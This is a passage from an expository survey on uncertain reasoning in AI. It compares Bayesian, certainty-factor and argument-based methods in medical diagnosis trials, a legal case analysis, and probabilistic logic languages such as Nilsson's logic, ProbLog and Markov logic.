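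- "a is not a bird", with confidence 0.5;
- "birds fly", with confidence 0.9.

One way to measure the support for "a flies" is to treat each item as a source that is either available or not, independently of the others. The two claims about a then give four equally likely cases.

| Available claims | Probability | Use "bird" whenever it is available | Use "bird" only if nothing opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
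| Both | 0.25 | yes | no |
| Only "a is a bird" | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| Only "a is not a bird" | 0.25 | no | no |
| Neither | 0.25 | no | no |
| Support for "a flies" | | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 |

An ordinary probabilistic logic program, in which some facts hold only with a stated probability, gives "a flies" a probability of 0.45. GK weighs the claims for and against "a is a bird" before it applies the rule, and equal claims cancel out. It then reports complete ignorance about whether a flies and identifies the disputed premise. If the claim that a is not a bird had a confidence of 0.2, the remaining support would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and "a flies" would have a confidence of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

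The difference comes from an assumption about how the two claims overlap. Tammet proves that, if we know only the two strengths, the support that survives opposition lies between two limits. It is lowest when the claims are available together as often as possible, and highest when this happens as rarely as possible. For two claims of 0.5, the limits are 0 and 0.5. The 0.9 rule changes them to 0 and 0.45, and assuming independence gives 0.225. GK always takes the lowest value, which is cautious but doesn't show that the support for a is actually that low.

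Whether any of these answers is right depends on what the confidence values mean. If 0.5 and 0.5 are one person's degrees of belief, they don't conflict. That person thinks a is as likely to be a bird as not, so a flies with probability at least 0.45. If the values are the reliabilities of two independent witnesses, Dempster's rule deletes the case in which both are reliable. That leaves a belief of 1/3 that a is a bird, and 0.3 that it flies. Tammet asks whoever supplies the values to state which meaning they intend, but GK's standard report does not enforce this.

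### What a selection rule would select

In *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity*, Bonissone and Decker (1985) proposed a small set of rules that would automatically pick a calculus to suit the context. They considered an infinite family of calculi, which differ in how they combine statements with "and" and "or". But people express uncertainty on coarse verbal scales, with terms such as "unlikely" or "very likely". When Bonissone and Decker compared calculi on scales of five, nine and thirteen terms, only a few gave notably different results.

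We can see why by applying three functions for "and" in this family to two premises with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, then rounding each result to the nearest step on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1.

| Function for "and" | Exact result | Scale of 5 terms | Scale of 13 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| The product | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The sum minus 1, but never below 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

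A designer whose experts use five words need not worry about the choice here. With thirteen words, the choice matters.

A working system followed. *Using T-Norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (2013), a paper from the late 1980s, describes a program called RUM with five such calculi. The builder assigns one calculus to each rule and one to each group of rules that support the same conclusion. Either a person or the program can change these assignments.

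Wise and Henrion derived the three functions in the table from probability by assuming, in turn, as much overlap as possible between the premises, independence, and as little overlap as possible. So when a program switches from the product to the smaller number, it is changing its assumption about whether the premises tend to be true together. For example, two sightings of a ship from the same radar overlap much more than two from different ships. A Bayesian network can represent the shared radar directly, so its builder need not change calculus to account for it. For numerical methods of this kind, then, Fox's third argument is mostly a case for choosing the right model of dependence.

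### By what standard?

Fox's argument is stronger where the methods differ in kind, as counting differs from Bayes' rule, but a system needs a standard for choosing between them. A natural standard is the type of uncertainty in the problem. Several researchers in Clark and colleagues favoured this approach in response to Alessandro Saffiotti's review, *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, which had treated the choice as a decision for each application. Lotfi Zadeh assigned vague words such as "young" to fuzzy logic, and problems with stated probabilities and no vagueness to Bayesian methods. Jim Baldwin used probability for missing data and fuzzy sets for concepts without a full definition.

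These schemes overlap but do not match, and Dominic Clark, who edited the exchange, concluded that no consensus had emerged. Building a program to follow Zadeh's scheme also means taking a side in the dispute, because Cheeseman would not have accepted that a vague word calls for a method other than probability.

Another standard is a list of desirable features, such as the thirteen from Piero Bonissone that Clark reprints. They include separate records of the evidence for and against each hypothesis, an explicit way to represent ignorance, and rules that don't assume all evidence is independent. No method has all of them. Belief functions represent ignorance well, but Dempster's rule, which combines them, requires independent evidence. To rank the methods, a program would have to weigh these features against one another, which is the same aggregation problem it was trying to solve.

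In practice the designer supplies the standard for choosing. *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues, 2019) describes a cleaning robot that must choose which of three boxes to carry to a store. It builds arguments from preferences for boxes near itself, boxes near the store and small boxes. It takes the box nearest to itself only because its designers ranked that preference first. If they had ranked nearness to the store first, it would have taken another box. The robot can use the ranking to explain its choice but cannot justify the ranking itself.

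### Does the choice need a probability?

A system can sometimes choose between methods without using probability. For example, a program can check with certainty whether its database contains a likelihood ratio for pain after meals, so it can follow a rule such as "use Bayes' rule if the numbers exist, and otherwise subtract the arguments against from the arguments for".

The choice does need one when it depends on something the program doesn't know. Suppose that counting picks the right diagnosis in 88% of common diseases but only 40% of rare ones. A full probability model is right in 90% of both, but it needs further tests, and the delay is as bad as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. If r is the probability that the patient has a rare disease, counting is better when

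0.88 − 0.48r > 0.85

that is, when r is below about 6%. A program that always counts is behaving as if r were that low.

The estimate of r can be rough, because it only matters whether r is above or below 6%, and a designer can settle it once for a whole clinic, so this doesn't lead to an endless series of choices about how to choose. But needing the estimate does give probability a special position among the calculi. Fox's system would treat Bayes' rule as one option on a list, but to choose well it would often have to estimate how likely each method is to fail.

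### Comparing the results

If a system uses different calculi for different claims, it must eventually compare their results. Suppose the support for a claim is 0.7 and the support against it is 0.4. Tammet calculates the results that several methods give for these numbers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract, as in GK and the original MYCIN | 0.30 |
| Treat the two sides as independent | 0.42 |
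| MYCIN's later formula | 0.50 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.58 |
| Average 0.7 with 1 − 0.4 | 0.65 |

Tammet warns that the methods' results are not estimates of the same quantity. So 0.42 from one method doesn't necessarily mean less support than 0.58 from another.

GK carries this risk because it switches between two calculations. It normally combines the proofs it has found. If it detects that a statement on the way to the answer is in dispute, it starts a more careful calculation, and if that fails, it returns the simpler result with a warning. In one test, GK reported the support for each of four people being a smoker. The third person got 0.30 from the simple method, which was adequate in that case. The fourth got 0.44, also from the simple method, because the careful calculation had failed. The reference model gave both people about 0.30, so anyone who sorted the list by number and ignored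 the warning would rank the fourth person above the third without good reason.

Other results differ in form. Tammet tested several reasoning programs on whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. GK reported ignorance, another program gave a probability of 0.5, and another gave the range from 0 to 1. One that compares arguments left the question undecided, and others returned two separate sets of conclusions. Tammet did not convert these answers to a common score because each conversion would add an assumption absent from the program. For example, replacing the range from 0 to 1 with its midpoint would treat complete ignorance as a probability of 0.5.

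We can compare two methods directly when they describe the same thing. For example, we can compare a certainty factor with a likelihood ratio because Heckerman showed how to convert one into the other. Otherwise we can compare only the decisions that the methods recommend, such as which drug to prescribe, and see how often each is right. Saffiotti, Umkehrer and Parsons (1994) complained that researchers had seldom analysed which method suits which kind of problem, so designers often had to choose arbitrarily. A program that chose for itself would also need evidence about which method suits the problem.

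## Which methods gave better decisions when tested?

To match methods to problems, designers need trials that test different methods on the same cases, but researchers have run few of them. More often, they compare the decisions of doctors given a program with those of doctors without one. Such a trial can show that the program helps, but not whether its way of handling uncertainty is the reason.

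In 1972 Tim de Dombal's group at Leeds tested a diagnostic program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program applied Bayes' rule and treated all findings as conditionally independent. It was right in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for the most senior doctor on each case. In 1979 eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis cases, including plans from the program MYCIN. They accepted MYCIN's plans in 65% of their judgments, and those of Stanford's own specialists in 43% to 63%. Both programs did better than the doctors they were compared with, although MYCIN's designers had rejected the method that the Leeds program used.

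### Rules and Bayes' rule on the same patients

In one of the earliest direct comparisons, *Alternatives to Bayes?* (1980), Fox, Barber and Bardhan tested a rule-based program for diagnosing dyspepsia (persistent indigestion) against one that used Bayes' rule. The two did about equally well. Simple ways of adding up reasons rank diagnoses much as Bayes' rule does when the diagnoses are about equally common and the findings about equally strong. Most patients with indigestion have one of a few common conditions, so the test favoured the rule-based program.

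In 1991, Tim Chard compared qualitative and probabilistic methods of diagnosis in a computer simulation in gynaecology. Fox and Krause noted that the methods disagreed only about rare diagnoses. The patients in a simulation come from a probability model, and no method can beat Bayes' rule on average when Bayes' rule uses that same model. The open question is therefore how much worse a simpler method does. The difference was small for common diseases, but a doctor may want a program mainly to catch the rare and dangerous ones.

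A trial on real patients with liver disease is more informative. In *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems* (2001), Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel tested two programs that separate teams had spent years building. A Dutch team wrote the rule-based program, which attaches certainty factors to its rules and covers nearly 80 disorders. A Polish and American team built the Bayesian network, which covers 11 diseases and takes its probabilities from patients' records.

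Only primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease that slowly destroys the small bile ducts, had enough patients in both teams' records. Each program had to decide whether a patient had it, using 46 findings that both could handle. Either program could also give no answer, which Onísko and colleagues took to be the network's result unless a conclusion had a probability of at least 50%. When the training and test records came from the same hospital, they trained the network on all the patients but one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every patient.

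| Patients | Program | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw (699) | Rules | 259 | 26 | 414 |
| | Network trained in Warsaw | 453 | 74 | 172 |
| | Network trained in Rotterdam | 246 | 21 | 432 |
| Rotterdam (181) | Rules | 154 | 3 | 24 |
| | Network trained in Rotterdam | 77 | 4 | 100 |
| | Network trained in Warsaw | 85 | 58 | 38 |

On the Warsaw patients, the network trained there gave 453 right answers and 74 wrong ones, while the rules gave 259 right and 26 wrong. Which program is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer scores 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, the rules score higher when c is more than about 4. A doctor who can easily order another test might well prefer the rules, which are more cautious.

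On the Rotterdam patients, whom the Dutch team had already used to evaluate its program, the rules did better than the network, whatever weight was given to errors. The network was trained on only 15 patients with the disease, and it gave no answer for more than half of the patients.

The fairest comparison is between the rules and the network trained in Rotterdam, both tested in Warsaw, because neither was built using Warsaw patients' records. The network got 246 answers right and 21 wrong, and the rules got 259 right and 26 wrong. The choice of method made almost no difference here, but training the network on local records added about 200 right answers.

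Moving the network the other way worsened its diagnoses much more. After training in Warsaw, it wrongly diagnosed 57 Rotterdam patients with the disease. Onísko and colleagues suspected that it had learned chance patterns in the Warsaw data. Different priors probably contributed too, since 40% of the Warsaw patients had the disease but only 8% of those in Rotterdam. If the symptoms are equally good evidence in both cities, a patient to whom the Warsaw network gives a probability of 50% has a probability of only about 12% in Rotterdam. A designer who knows the local rate can correct this by changing one prior. The rules can't be corrected this way because certainty factors leave out the prior, but for the same reason they did not carry Warsaw's prior to Rotterdam.

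The trial is also relevant to Fox's complaint that numbers take too much work to obtain. Writing the rules took about 150 hours of meetings with a liver specialist over four years. Designing the network's structure took about 50 hours with experts, and a program learned the numbers from patient records. But the network took longer per disease, and it relied on a clinic that had kept careful records since 1990, with over 200 findings for each patient. Onísko and colleagues found the rules easier to check, because a developer can follow the program's reasoning step by step, but they found the network easier to fit to new data.

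The shared list of 46 findings probably put the rule-based program at a disadvantage, since it normally uses 118 variables. Its designers had also made it withhold conclusions when nobody had checked for a finding. Because its rules carry certainty factors, the trial compares hand-written classifications with a model learned from data and doesn't test Fox's method of weighing arguments.

### The same probabilities combined in three ways

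Pathfinder, a large expert system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, allowed a cleaner test of the combining rules alone. Heckerman (2016), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988, gave three methods the same findings and the same expert's probabilities:

1. Bayes' rule, assuming that findings are conditionally independent given each disease.
2. A method close to MYCIN's, which multiplies odds by likelihood ratios and assumes that findings are also independent given the absence of each disease.
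3. A method inspired by belief functions.

He proposed judging the answers by the decisions they would lead to. According to Stanford University's *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, Bayes' rule did considerably better than the other two, even with its crude independence assumption. A full Bayesian network, which represents the links between findings, did best.

To see how the second method goes wrong, suppose a patient has exactly one of three equally common diseases, A, B and C. Each of five findings occurs in 50% of patients with A, 90% of those with B and 10% of those with C, and this patient has all five.

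| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| Odds method | 33% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| Odds method, rescaled to add up to 100% | 25% | 75% | under 0.1% |

The odds method compares A with the average of B and C. That average is 50%, the same as A's figure, so no finding counts against A. But the first few findings almost rule out C, and after that the method should compare A with B alone, which explains each finding much better than A does. MYCIN's formula doesn't account for how earlier findings have changed the list of rivals.

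Pathfinder misdiagnosed 10% of cases because some of its probabilities were wrongly set to zero. If an expert says that a feature never occurs in a disease, seeing it once rules the disease out, whatever the other evidence. Suppose the other findings favour the disease by 1,000 to 1, and the feature occurs in half of patients with the rival disease. If the feature's probability in the first disease is set to 0.01 instead of zero, the odds are still 20 to 1 in that disease's favour.

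Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues found that diagnosis with Bayesian networks tolerates very rough probabilities. They multiplied the odds by random factors, which could never turn a small probability into zero. So an expert can guess between 0.01 and 0.05 without much harm, but the finding doesn't cover an expert who says "never" about something that is only unlikely.

In a further evaluation of Pathfinder, published in 1992, Heckerman and Bharat Nathwani found that representing the links between findings was cost-effective, and that the full network was at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge.

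These results are strong evidence against the other two methods as ways to combine an expert's probabilities. They are weaker evidence about what to do when the expert can't supply any, because Heckerman's comparison made the other methods start from numbers that their supporters might never have collected. The diseases in Pathfinder also exclude one another, which suits the simple version of Bayes' rule, whereas a patient on a general ward may well have two diseases at once.

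### Doctors with a program and doctors without

Fox's main evidence for argument-based methods comes from three medical programs that his colleagues built and tested. He presented them as proof that a system can be useful without precise probabilities.

CAPSULE, the prescribing program, ranks drugs by the arguments for and against them, which it draws from nine factors such as side effects, interactions and cost. Fox wrote that it increased agreement with experts by 70% and halved the number of times that doctors missed a cheaper but equally effective drug. Robert Walton and colleagues' 1997 report of the trial in the *BMJ* gives smaller figures. In that trial, 42 doctors prescribed for 36 simulated cases with three levels of support.

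| Support | Cases in which doctors missed a cheaper, equally effective drug (median) | Prescribing score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| An alphabetical list of drugs | 50% | 6.0 |
| A list of preferred drugs | 36% | 6.8 |
| The same list, with explanations | 35% | 6.7 |

The improvement is real, but a fall from 50% to 35% is a reduction of less than a third. The last two rows are more relevant to Fox's theory. He valued arguments partly because people can inspect them, yet doctors who could read the reasons for each suggestion did no better than those who saw only the list. The trial also didn't include a program that ranked the same drugs by expected utility, so it doesn't show that counting arguments was the best way to produce the list.

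CADMIUM is a program that helps people read mammograms. It measures features of the image and turns them into arguments, all of equal weight, that an abnormality is malignant or benign. Fox reports that it clearly improved the diagnoses of the radiographers who tested it. But the program also processed the images, so the benefit may have come from better measurements rather than from counting arguments.

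The arguments themselves needed correcting. Alberdi, Taylor and Lee (2004), in *Elicitation and Representation of Expert Knowledge for Computer Aided Diagnosis in Mammography*, recall that radiologists found the original knowledge base, drawn from textbooks and articles, confusing and partly wrong. For its successor, CADMIUM II, they asked ten radiologists to describe 40 sets of calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. Follow-up or a biopsy had shown 29 to be benign and 11 malignant. They kept the descriptions that best separated the two groups and sorted them into strong and weak arguments.

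For example, "big" described 8 of the 29 benign sets and none of the 11 malignant ones, so it became a strong argument for a benign diagnosis. The designers were now grading arguments by how often each finding occurs with each diagnosis, the same information used in a likelihood ratio. Because their sample was small, a finding that never appeared with a diagnosis might still occur with it, as with Pathfinder's zeros. If one in ten malignant sets were big, there would still be a 31% chance of finding none among 11.

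Fox's third program, RAGs, assesses whether a woman's family history suggests an inherited risk of breast cancer. Each rule that applies adds 1, 2 or 3 points, and the total places her at ordinary, moderate or high risk. Fox reports that RAGs and the leading statistical software gave identical results for 50 families. This direct comparison is a good result for simple weights, but 50 families are too few to establish that the two always agree. Even if they disagreed about one family in 20 on average, there would be an 8% chance that they agreed on all 50.

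The agreement is also less independent than it sounds. According to *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 2000), the referral guidelines in RAGs rest on the Claus model, a statistical model of breast cancer risk fitted to data on 4,730 cases. RAGs can work without probabilities because researchers have already calculated them and summarized the results in rules and weights that are easier to use.

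Emery and colleagues also ran a trial with 36 of the 100 general practitioners they wrote to in Buckinghamshire. Each doctor managed 18 invented cases, six with RAGs, six with pen and paper, and six with Cyrillic, a program for clinical geneticists that uses the same Claus model but reports numerical risks. A separate panel of experts had decided whether each woman should stay with her doctor or go to a breast unit or a genetics clinic.

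| Median result | RAGs | Cyrillic | Pen and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, out of 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate family trees, out of 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Seconds per case | 178 | 203 | 124 |

One possible reason is that RAGs presents qualitative evidence for or against a risk, which its designers argue in *RAGs* (2018), a paper from 2001, is easier to understand than numerical probabilities. But RAGs also told doctors what to do next, and Cyrillic did not. Emery and colleagues thought this was the most important difference, and said they had set out to compare levels of support, not two ways of presenting the same information. RAGs was also easier to use, and most of the errors doctors made with it were data entry mistakes.

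An earlier study, *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 1999), gives Cyrillic's estimates for two invented patients, which are examples of what a doctor had to work with.

| | Pam, 30 | Sheila, 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives with breast or ovarian cancer | Mother, aunt and grandmother | Mother, grandmother and great-aunt |
| Probability of carrying a risky gene | 43% | 7% |
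| Lifetime probability of breast cancer | 40% | 13% |
| Verdict from RAGs | High risk | Low risk |

Three relatives on each side look like equally strong reasons for concern, so counting them would not distinguish the two women. Doctors who used RAGs were often surprised by its assessment of Sheila, and some had already begun to warn her that her risk was high. Her 13% risk is close to the 9% for women in general, but a doctor who sees only "13%" has to know both the usual figure and the level at which a referral is worthwhile. In decision theory, that level depends on the costs and benefits of a referral. Cyrillic gave the probability and left the doctor to decide whether to refer, whereas RAGs had the decision built in. A program could report Cyrillic's probability together with a referral recommendation, but the trial didn't test that combination.

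A later program, GRAIDS, was tested in real practices rather than on invented cases. *The GRAIDS Trial* (Emery, 2005) describes how researchers randomly divided 45 practices in eastern England into a group with the program and a comparison group with a teaching session and printed guidelines. Cancer Research UK's *New computer software helps GPs spot family cancer risk* (2007) reports that doctors with the program referred patients with a family history of breast or bowel cancer more effectively. This is better evidence that such software improves care than invented cases can provide. However, the trial did not compare arguments with probabilities, since the comparison practices had no rival program.

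### The Simonshaven case

All of these trials had an agreed right answer, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's decision, but a criminal court usually has none. In 2020 the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published several analyses of one Dutch case. A woman had died violently during a walk in the woods near Simonshaven. Her husband said that a stranger had attacked them, and a court convicted him of killing her.

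Henry Prakken analysed the case by building arguments that run from a piece of evidence, through general rules about how the world works, to a conclusion, and then looking for attacks on each step. An argument might start from a witness who saw nobody else in the woods and use the rule that witnesses usually notice strangers. An opponent can argue that the rule doesn't apply because the woods were dense, or offer a separate reason to think that a stranger was there. The method shows each source of doubt. But when two arguments conflict, somebody still has to judge which is stronger, and the method doesn't show how much the remaining doubts add up to.

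Peter van Koppen and Anne Ruth Mackor compared whole scenarios, such as one in which the husband killed his wife and one in which a stranger did. They judged each scenario by how well it explained all the evidence. A fact that both scenarios explain equally well favours neither, so this method keeps attention on the facts that distinguish them. It also guards against a danger in Prakken's approach, that separately convincing arguments might not fit together into any possible course of events. But the best of the scenarios compared may still be improbable, as Cheeseman said of ranked diagnoses.

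Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and two colleagues built a Bayesian network for the case at a workshop in Cambridge, in about 26 hours of combined work. Under their assumptions, the evidence gave a 74% probability that the husband was guilty. They then varied the most doubtful numbers over the range a prosecutor or defender might find reasonable. The probability generally stayed fairly high but below 95%, the level they took a criminal conviction to require.

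Only the network shows how much more evidence the prosecution would need. Going from 74% to 95% means raising the odds from about 3 to 1 to 19 to 1, which would take further independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7. But a judge would have to examine the graph and its tables to find out which assumptions produced the 74%. The four people who built the network chose the graph and the numbers in the tables by their own judgment, with no statistics for most of the numbers.

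Nobody can score the three analyses for accuracy, because there is no independent record of what happened in the woods. We can only compare what each would let a judge check. A judge who doubts a witness can immediately find the affected step in Prakken's diagram, and can use the network to see whether that doubt would change the verdict.

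## Can logic and probability be joined in one formal language?

A judge in the Simonshaven case could use both Prakken's chains of argument and the network's 74%. To get both from one system, a designer needs a formal language that can express rules such as "whoever hears the alarm calls the police" as well as probabilities such as 0.8. Logicians and computer scientists have built several such languages, most of which start from possible worlds.

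### Weighing possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way things could be, so every statement is either true or false in it. In logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every world where all the premises are true. In probability, each world has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Stuart Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) builds on these two definitions. The definitions agree when the premises have probability 1, because all the weight then lies in worlds where the premises are true, and anything that follows from them also has probability 1.

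We need the worlds because the probabilities of separate statements don't determine the probability that they are true together. In classical logic, the truth values of two statements fix the truth value of their "and", but Hosni and Landes (2023) show in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* why probabilities don't work this way. Suppose the probability of an ulcer is 0.5, so the probability of no ulcer is also 0.5. Then "ulcer and ulcer" has a probability of 0.5, but "ulcer and no ulcer" has a probability of 0. Cox's function for "x and y" avoids the problem because one of its inputs is the belief in x given y.

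### Nilsson's probabilistic logic

Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) attached probabilities directly to the statements of ordinary logic. For example, A might have a probability of 0.7 and "A implies B" a probability of 0.8. There are four kinds of world, because A and B can each be true or false, and "A implies B" is false only where A is true and B is false.

| A | B | "A implies B" | Probability |
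|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.5 |
| True | False | False | 0.2 |
| False | True | True | Between 0 and 0.3 |
| False | False | True | The rest of the 0.3 |

The second row must have 0.2, because it is the only one in which "A implies B" is false. The two rows where A is true must add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.5 for the first. The other 0.3 can go to either of the last two rows in any proportion, so the probability of B lies between 0.5 and 0.8. In general,

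P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A implies B)

George Boole claimed in 1854 to have a general method for finding such limits. Nilsson also showed how to pick a single value by maximum entropy, which here splits the 0.3 equally and gives B a probability of 0.65.

The probability of "A implies B" is not P(B | A). In the table, B is true in 0.5 of the 0.7 where A is true, so P(B | A) is about 0.71, while the probability of "A implies B" is 0.8. The gap can be much larger. Of the 1,000 patients with unexplained weight loss in the earlier example, 80 had an ulcer with pain after meals and 20 had an ulcer without it. "If she has an ulcer, she has pain" is false only for the 20, so its probability is 0.98. "If she has an ulcer, she has no pain" is false only for the 80, so its probability is 0.92. Both probabilities are high because 900 of the patients have no ulcer, and a rule about ulcers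 is automatically true of them.

An expert who says that ulcers cause pain 80% of the time means that the probability of pain given an ulcer is 0.8. If a programmer instead enters 0.8 as the probability of "ulcer implies pain", the numbers contradict each other. The probability of an ulcer is 0.1, and the implication is true whenever there is no ulcer, so its probability must be at least 0.9. Nilsson suggested moving such inconsistent numbers to nearby consistent ones, but here that would hide the programmer's misunderstanding.

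Nilsson handled new evidence separately, updating the probability of B after learning A by dividing the probability of "B and A" by that of A. Reasoning with exceptions requires this step, because adding more statements with probabilities can only narrow the range for B within its old limits, whereas learning that Tweety is a penguin must sharply reduce our belief that Tweety flies. Nilsson also regarded the full calculation as usually impractical, since even a dozen statements can have 4,096 combinations of truth values.

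### Programs with uncertain facts

In the 1990s David Poole, who had earlier proposed preferring the more specific default, and Taisuke Sato developed languages that give every statement one exact probability. They put probabilities only on certain basic facts, treat those facts as independent, and leave the rules exact. The result is a probabilistic logic program. The language ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2007, works in this way. Here is a small ProbLog program about an alarm and two neighbours:

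```
0.5::alarm.
0.8::hears(mary).
0.6::hears(john).
calls(X) :- alarm, hears(X).
help :- calls(X).
```

The alarm sounds with probability 0.5. Mary would hear it with probability 0.8, and John with probability 0.6. The sign ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any person. So a person calls if the alarm sounds and that person hears it, and help comes if anybody calls. Anything the facts and rules don't prove counts as false, just as the travel agent assumes that a flight missing from the database doesn't exist.

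Each way of choosing which uncertain facts are true gives one world, and the rules settle everything else in it.

| Alarm | Mary hears | John hears | Probability | Help comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 | No |
| No | Either | Either | 0.5 | No |

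Help comes with probability 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.46.

A program that searches for proofs will find two. One uses the alarm and Mary's hearing, and has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The other uses the alarm and John's hearing, and has a probability of 0.30. Adding these gives 0.70, which counts twice the worlds where both neighbours hear the alarm. Treating the proofs as independent gives 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.58. This is MYCIN's formula for two favourable rules and also Bernoulli's rule, which Fox and colleagues used for arguments. It is wrong here because both proofs depend on the same alarm. It would be right if each neighbour listened to a separate alarm.

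To get 0.46 from the proofs, the program must add to the first proof's probability only the probability of the worlds that proof doesn't cover: 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2. It also needs all the proofs, since stopping after Mary's would give 0.40. In *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) showed how to put limits on the answer when the program stops early. The proofs found so far give a lower limit, and treating every unfinished proof as successful gives an upper one. If the program has finished Mary's proof but has used only the alarm in John's, the answer lies between 0.40 and 0.50. Tammet's program GK also tracks the uncertain premises that different proofs share.

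Such programs can also explain away evidence, as Bayesian networks do. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, use a program in which a burglary has a probability of 0.1, an earthquake has a probability of 0.2, and either sets off the alarm. The alarm sounds with probability 0.28, so hearing it raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36. Learning that there was an earthquake then lowers it back to 0.1, although the program's only rules about the alarm are "alarm if burglary" and "alarm if earthquake".

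A programmer can also express a conditional probability by adding an uncertain fact to a rule. If A has a probability of 0.7, the rule "B if A and C", where C has a probability of 0.8, makes P(B | A) equal to 0.8. The program then gives B a probability of 0.56. P(A) and P(B | A) alone would allow any probability for B from 0.56 to 0.86, depending on how often B happens without A. The program reaches 0.56 by assuming that B never happens without a reason listed in the rules. That assumption suits an alarm with known causes better than weight loss, which may have a cause nobody has thought of.

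### The cost of counting worlds

Fierens and colleagues convert a program, the question and the evidence into one formula made of "and", "or" and "not", then add up the weights of the worlds where that formula is true. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes this procedure, weighted model counting, as a dominant framework for probabilistic reasoning. Researchers also use it for Bayesian networks.

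A program with 100 uncertain facts has 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, but a good solver doesn't go through them one at a time. In the alarm example it can calculate 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4), because after an alarm, help fails to come only if both neighbours miss it. With 100 neighbours, the same pattern needs only about 100 multiplications. The calculation gets hard when many proofs share facts without such a pattern. Even a network with a few dozen links can have a million paths between two points. Kimmig and colleagues wanted to search a network of about a million genes, proteins and other biological items, joined by six million links, many of them uncertain.

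In the worst case, weighted model counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. No known method always avoids exponential growth, but better ways of storing the formula have helped a great deal. Kimmig and colleagues report that an earlier technique could handle about ten proofs, while theirs handles tens of thousands.

Recent systems use neural networks to supply the probabilities. In DeepProbLog, from 2018, a network might assign a handwritten digit a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8. It might assign a second digit a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 0. The logic program contains the rules of addition, so it can combine the two ways of making 8, 3 + 5 and 8 + 0, to get a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The system can also train the network to recognise the digits when given only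 their correct sum.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) reports a new version that is several orders of magnitude faster at this task than the original on an ordinary processor, and faster still on a graphics chip. *XLOG* (2026) describes a system that runs both exact counting and random sampling on graphics chips. Faster hardware doesn't remove the worst case, so *DeepProofLog* (2025) avoids counting worlds. It puts the probabilities on derivations, the sequences of steps in a proof search. Since a random search follows one derivation at a time, the program can add up the probabilities of the successful ones. But the total is the chance that a random search proves the claim, which may differ from the chance that the claim is true.

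With *DeepLog* (2026), a designer can replace probabilistic logic with fuzzy logic, keep everything else fixed, and compare the results. Fox and colleagues designed their interchangeable "dictionaries" of signs in 1993 for the same kind of flexibility.

### Markov logic and unknown objects

Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos proposed in 2006, attaches weights to logical rules. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible, and its probability falls further with each instance of the rule it breaks. Domingos and Lowd (2019) present Markov logic as a general way to join logical and statistical AI, and list applications from language understanding to robotics.

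Russell objects that these weights depend on how many objects there are. Suppose the only rule is "if Tom is infectious, his neighbour falls ill", and each neighbour for whom the rule fails makes a world three times less probable. With one neighbour, the four worlds have these weights:

| | Neighbour ill | Neighbour well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom infectious | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tom not infectious | 3 | 3 | 6 |

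In this Markov logic example, a single weighted rule links Tom to each of his neighbours, and with one neighbour he is infectious with probability 4/10. With ten neighbours, the total weights for Tom being infectious and not infectious become 4¹⁰ and 6¹⁰, and the probability falls to about 0.02, although we have learned nothing about any of the neighbours. In a Bayesian network with an arrow from Tom to each neighbour, neighbours we know nothing about would not change Tom's probability. A designer can reproduce that network in Markov logic by choosing several weights together, but not by putting a single weight on a natural-looking rule.

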